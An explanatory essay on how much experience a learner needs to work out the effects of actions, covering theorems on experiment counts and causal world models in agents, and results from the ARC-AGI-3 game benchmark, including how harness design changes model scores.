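The number of actions a learner needs to learn the effects of actions depends on what it already knows and on how much of what it learns about one thing applies to others, so no fixed number is enough in general. Mathematical results on causal learning show how strong this dependence is. The best practical test is a set of unfamiliar video games released in 2026, in which one language model now needs fewer moves than a typical person to work out the rules and win.

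### Counting experiments

*On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) works out how many experiments it takes to find every cause-and-effect relation among N variables. An experiment here means setting one or more variables at random, as the coin flip did for the drug, and then collecting as much data as necessary. If each experiment can randomise only one variable, N − 1 experiments are always enough. If each can randomise any number at once, log₂(N) + 1, rounded down, are enough. In the worst case, a learner needs all of them.

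Suppose a web server has three variables: the number of users, the memory in use and the response time. More users take up more memory, and both slow the responses. All three rise and fall together in the server's records, so the records can't show which causes which. Causal arrows can connect three variables in 25 ways without forming loops.

An engineer first sets the memory in use at random, whatever the users are doing, and finds three things:

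- Responses slow down when memory is full, so memory affects response time.
- Memory and the number of users no longer vary together, so memory doesn't affect the number of users. Either users affect memory or the two are unconnected.
- Response time still varies with the number of users. If slow responses drove users away, memory would affect users through response time, and those two would vary together. They don't, so users must affect response time.

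The engineer then sets the number of users at random by sending in simulated visitors. Memory use rises with the number of users, so the last arrow runs from users to memory use. Two experiments were enough, which matches both formulas, since 3 − 1 is 2 and log₂(3) + 1 is about 2.6, which rounds down to 2.

The server's ordinary records could have replaced the second experiment. Memory and users vary together in the records however the engineer sorts the data, so there must be an arrow between them. The first experiment rules out one direction, so the arrow must point the other way. Eberhardt and colleagues count observation as an experiment that randomises nothing, and their most efficient strategy for 1,024 variables includes one such experiment.

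That strategy gives every variable a different ten-digit binary number. The first experiment randomises the variables whose first digit is 1, the second those whose second digit is 1, and so on. Any two variables differ in at least one digit, so at least one experiment randomises one of them and not the other, which shows whether the randomised variable affects the other. Ten experiments and one round of observation are therefore enough to determine the causal relation between every pair. A learner that can randomise only 16 variables at a time needs 191 experiments, and one that can randomise only a single variable at a time needs 1,023.

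A software agent usually changes one thing at a time. If it needed 1,000 actions to measure each change reliably, the 77 million actions in the central estimate for Xiaomi's agent would cover about 77,000 variables. But the formulas assume that no hidden cause affects two of the variables, that there are no feedback loops and that the data have no sampling error. For this reason, Eberhardt and colleagues describe their figures as the lowest of worst-case bounds. They conjecture that N single-variable experiments would be enough even with hidden causes, which would hardly change the total for a large N.

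### Thirty switches

The formulas also assume that the learner starts without any idea of how the variables are connected. Eberhardt and colleagues note that they don't apply when prior knowledge rules some connections out, and a panel with 30 switches and 30 lamps shows how much that can save:

| What the learner takes for granted | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing: a press may do something different for every combination of the other switches | 32 billion |
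| Only pairs of switches can interact | 465 |
| Each switch does the same thing whatever the others are doing | 30 |
| Each switch controls the lamp above it, as on other panels | 1, as a check |

The first row is the 30 possible presses multiplied by the 2³⁰ positions the panel can be in. The second is the 30 switches tested alone plus the 435 pairs. A run of 77 million actions would cover about 0.2% of the first row but would be 165,000 times as many as the second row requires.

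A learner can have the knowledge in the last rows before it touches the panel, from reading about panels or using others, but this knowledge saves tests only if it is right. A learner that expects every switch to work alone won't find the lamp that needs two switches at once. Adults tend to make this mistake with the blicket detector. Knowledge also carries over only as far as the mechanisms are shared. If a second panel works like the first, the learner needs no more tests, but if it works differently, a million presses on the first are little help. He and colleagues found that new environments teach more than repeated attempts, which fits this, since a new environment can show that an assumption was wrong.

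So it is unsurprising that a child can learn so much from a few million actions. This also means that we can't tell whether a language model has had enough experience by counting its actions, unless we also know what it learned from text.

### What a robust agent must know

Theorists can also reason from what an agent can do to what it must have learned. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes one decision, such as a diagnosis, and gets a score that depends on the decision and on a state of the world that the decision doesn't change. Somebody then fixes a variable in the world at one value, shifts it, or chooses at random between several such changes. The agent knows what the change was but can't practise afterwards. A doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has already had a certain drug is in this position.

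Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all such problems, if the agent still makes the best decision after every change of this kind, its decisions determine the complete causal model of everything that affects the score. If the agent falls short of the best score by at most a small amount δ, its decisions give an approximate model, which may miss weak connections and has errors that grow in proportion to δ. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions after every change.

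The proof relies on finding the points where the agent's decision changes. Suppose an agent bets on whether a lamp is on and scores 1 for a correct bet. An observer who sees only the bets wants to find P(lamp on | do(switch on)), whose true value is 0.8. The observer tells the agent that somebody has turned the switch on with probability q, and has otherwise forced the lamp off. The chance that the lamp is on is then 0.8q. A good agent bets "on" when this is above 0.5, so its bet changes at q = 0.625. The observer finds this point by trying different values of q, then calculates 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8. Repeating this with the switch turned off shows whether the switch affects the lamp.

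The theorem gives a reason to doubt that an agent could cope with every such change by matching surface patterns. But its conditions include every possible intervention on every relevant variable, and nobody has shown that a language model meets them. The proof also covers only decisions that don't change the relevant part of the world, so it applies to a diagnosis but not to a repair, although Richens and Everitt expect that it can be extended.

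The theorem also doesn't establish how much experience an agent needs or what kind. Richens and Everitt point out that rewarding an agent for doing well in many settings gives it an incentive to learn what causes what, but that it can't learn this if its training data fit several answers equally well. It is hard to say whether pretraining text has this problem. Records like the drug totals would leave the answer open however many there were, but text that also includes the results of randomised trials might settle it, and a model could then meet the theorem's conditions without having acted.

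### What a general agent must know

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel et al., 2025) extends the argument to agents whose actions change the world. It assumes an environment with fixed rules and a finite number of states, where every state can be reached from every other and the agent always sees which state it is in. The agent is given goals, each of which is a sequence of steps or a choice between two such sequences. A goal's depth is its number of steps. The paper also assumes that for every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

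Under these conditions, an observer can work out from the agent's choices alone how likely each action is to lead from any state to any other. If P is the true probability, the error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof uses either-or goals. For example, suppose a vending machine drops a can with an unknown probability each time a robot presses its button. The robot can choose between getting at most 30 cans from 50 presses and getting more than 30. A competent robot chooses the likelier goal, and its first action reveals which one it chose. An observer repeats the test with other cut-offs. If the robot switches goals at a cut-off of 35, the probability is about 35/50, or 0.7. Longer goals give a more precise estimate, just as 50 coin flips reveal more about a coin than five.

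The formula gives these limits on the error:

| Depth of goals | Shortfall δ | True probability | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 50 | 10% | 0.5 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 0.5 | 0.07 |
| 50 | 10% | 0.01 | 0.02 |

In the first row, the limit is too loose to provide any information. In the fourth, the agent may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but its choices still contain an accurate model because its goals are so long. In the last row, the error of 0.02 is twice the true probability, so a competent agent could act as though the event never happened. For example, if one command in a hundred of a certain kind destroys a database, an agent could be good at 50-step goals without having learned this.

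Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents trained on records of random actions in a small random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions. The observer still recovered the environment's rules with a low average error, which shrank as the agents mastered longer goals.

The theorem does not cover agents that pursue only goals they can reach with their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind need not contain any model of what follows from its actions. Single-answer RL resembles this case because the attempt ends after one response, so the theorem gives no reason to expect it to produce a world model. Agentic training with long rollouts is closer to the case the theorem covers.

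Even so, the theorem applies to one environment at a time. An agent that can reach any goal in a terminal must contain a model of the terminal, but not necessarily of a kitchen. Real environments also hide most of their state. For example, a model sees a program's source code only one file at a time. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims to extend the result to settings with hidden state and chance. The theorem doesn't show that an agent uses its model to plan. *Qwen-AgentWorld* cites it as proof that general-purpose agents need a world model, and argues that developers have neglected this side of training. But if a capable agent already contains such a model, the theorem isn't evidence that training a separate simulator would help.

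Together, the two theorems imply that coping with a new environment takes more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. If a red light and a buzzer on a control panel always come on together, an agent that knows which buttons set them both off can achieve any goal on the panel without knowing whether the light triggers the buzzer or the buzzer triggers the light. It needs to know this once a technician disconnects the light. A developer could therefore add any number of tasks on the original panel without teaching the agent what it needs for the altered one.

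Some environments may be too complex or changeable for anyone to model well in advance. Richens and colleagues conclude that no agent can be guaranteed to reach long-term goals in such environments, and that agents there will have to keep learning as they act, at whatever speed the environment responds. Markets and many interactions with people are probably examples.

### Games without instructions

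The theorems describe ideal agents, so we need experiments to find out whether real models can work out unfamiliar rules. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation built to measure this. It consists of 135 small games, 25 of them public. A player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the aim. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures, and rely only on ideas such as objects, symmetry, gravity and pursuit.

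The designers also tried to keep the games from sharing mechanisms, so that a player couldn't treat one game as a copy of another. They checked whether a single program could solve two games and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games were probably too similar.

The score depends directly on how much experience the model uses. If a good human player finishes a level in *h* moves and the model takes *a* moves, the model scores (*h*/*a*)² on that level. A model that needs twice as many moves as the human gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total.

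Humans solve 100% of the games in the sense that the foundation kept a game if at least two of the ten members of the public who tried it finished every level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from play logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

The best model at the benchmark's release in March 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. A model that finished only the first level of every five-level game at human speed would have scored 6.7%, so the models of that time could barely start the games. Six months later, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under one set of conditions and 99.9% under another. Both scores come from the 55 semi-private games, which developers can't download.

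### What the model remembers

The two conditions differ in the harness, the program that passes the game's screens to the model and its moves back to the game. In July, OpenAI examined the foundation's standard harness to find out why an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored only 7.8%. It found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and the short notes it had sent with them.

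The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so the conversation could hold at most about 42 screens. The sixth level of one public game takes about 50 moves, so the level's first screens would have been dropped before a model finished it.

With its reasoning retained and older history summarised instead of cut off, GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games and wrote a sixth as much text. ARC Prize's second harness, the Provider Adapter, uses these two features. Astra's scores depend on the harness far more than on how much reasoning the model may do:

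| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects a widespread comparison, also made in TNW's own coverage, between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter, while Sol's came from the standard harness. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large increase over Sol.

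OpenAI argues that its settings are fairer because its models train and work with them. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it treats every developer's model the same, and because it believes a general system should be able to keep its own notes. Both arguments are reasonable, but they concern different abilities. The Provider Adapter is the better guide to how much experience a model needs, because a model in the standard harness, unlike a person, loses its reasoning after every move, and with it part of what it learned from experience.

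With the Provider Adapter and the maximum setting, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The human figure includes only people who finished the level, which makes the comparison harder for the model. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer moves than models even after models could finish the games. Instead, once a leading model has understood a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

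Developers have since released newer models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has overtaken Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a general index of ability, but that index doesn't measure learning in new games. ARC-AGI-3 scores with the Provider Adapter can't go any higher, so they couldn't show an improvement either.

### How far does the ability reach?

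Astra's weights didn't change while it played, so whatever it learned about a game stayed in its context and notes. The ability to learn this quickly had to come from its training, which combined pretraining on text with RL. One explanation is that wide reading and practice at a few kinds of task are enough to produce this ability. The model would get ideas about how things might work from reading, learn to test them through practice, and then need only a handful of moves to find the right one.

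The way Astra played supports this. It took notes in its own compact shorthand, recording where things were, what each control did and which moves to make next. In another test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, added combat rules and then a model of moving patrols, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened. Astra was using its programming skill to study something it hadn't met before. The same approach could work for anything whose rules can be written as a program.

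The other explanation is that the games were closer to the model's training than they looked. They are programs that return text, give the same result for the same move and have a definite end, like a software container. ARC Prize notes that the games have a narrow scope and fixed rules and don't represent the complexity of the real world. A shop whose customers change their minds would be much harder to learn in 50 moves.

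Developers may also have trained on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* describes evidence that this happened with the foundation's earlier puzzles, which present coloured grids as numbers. Google's Gemini 3 correctly called 3 green and 6 magenta, although nobody had told it the colour code or named the benchmark. A developer could generate millions of similar puzzles and train on them, leaving the model much less to work out for itself. The private ARC-AGI-3 games are deliberately different from the public ones, which makes this harder but not impossible. ARC Prize's account of Astra's results doesn't cover what the model trained on.

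An earlier experiment shows that success in one of these games may not carry over to another. Researchers designed harnesses around three public games and then tried them on the rest. With one harness, Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0.0% on another. In the same paper, the foundation argued that models reason well only where their pretraining covers the subject and training can check answers exactly. Astra's results weaken that argument for small games with fixed rules, but not for subjects in which nobody can check an answer quickly.

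In a position paper, Zhang and colleagues make the similar claim that the performance of agents in general often collapses when the rules change. ARC-AGI-3 is now a strong counterexample, at least for the best model with the right harness. Smaller and older models may still behave as the paper describes.

Scores on games measure prediction only indirectly, because a player can win with a partly wrong idea of the rules. Studies that test whether models can predict the results of actions are more direct, but their findings are mixed. When Shrivastava and colleagues trained a model to predict terminal output, it improved mostly on tasks like those in training, even though the other tasks also used the command line.

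The Qwen team's results point the other way, since training on terminal records alone also improved predictions for software engineering, search and tool servers. *Qwen-AgentWorld* offers a reason when it lists what accurate prediction requires: reasoning, knowledge, following instructions and keeping track of a long history. A model can get better at reasoning, following instructions and tracking history in a terminal, then use those skills anywhere. Knowledge of other domains has to come from elsewhere, such as pretraining text.

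All of these domains are software, so neither study tests the effects of actions on objects, bodies or other people. A better test would vary both how much people have written about a subject and whether the model has acted in it. Cooking has a vast literature but almost no agentic training, while a company's private software might have a lot of agentic training but little written about it. Researchers could ask a model, before and after agentic RL, to predict the results of real experiments that finished after its training data ended. If wide reading plus narrow practice is enough, agentic RL on software should improve predictions about cooking, and the improvement should be larger for subjects with more written about them. If the model improves only in areas close to its agentic training, only its predictions about software should get better.

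The questions would have to be about interventions, such as what happens to a particular cake if the baker doubles the sugar and changes nothing else. A model could tell from recipes alone whether cakes with more sugar are usually moister.
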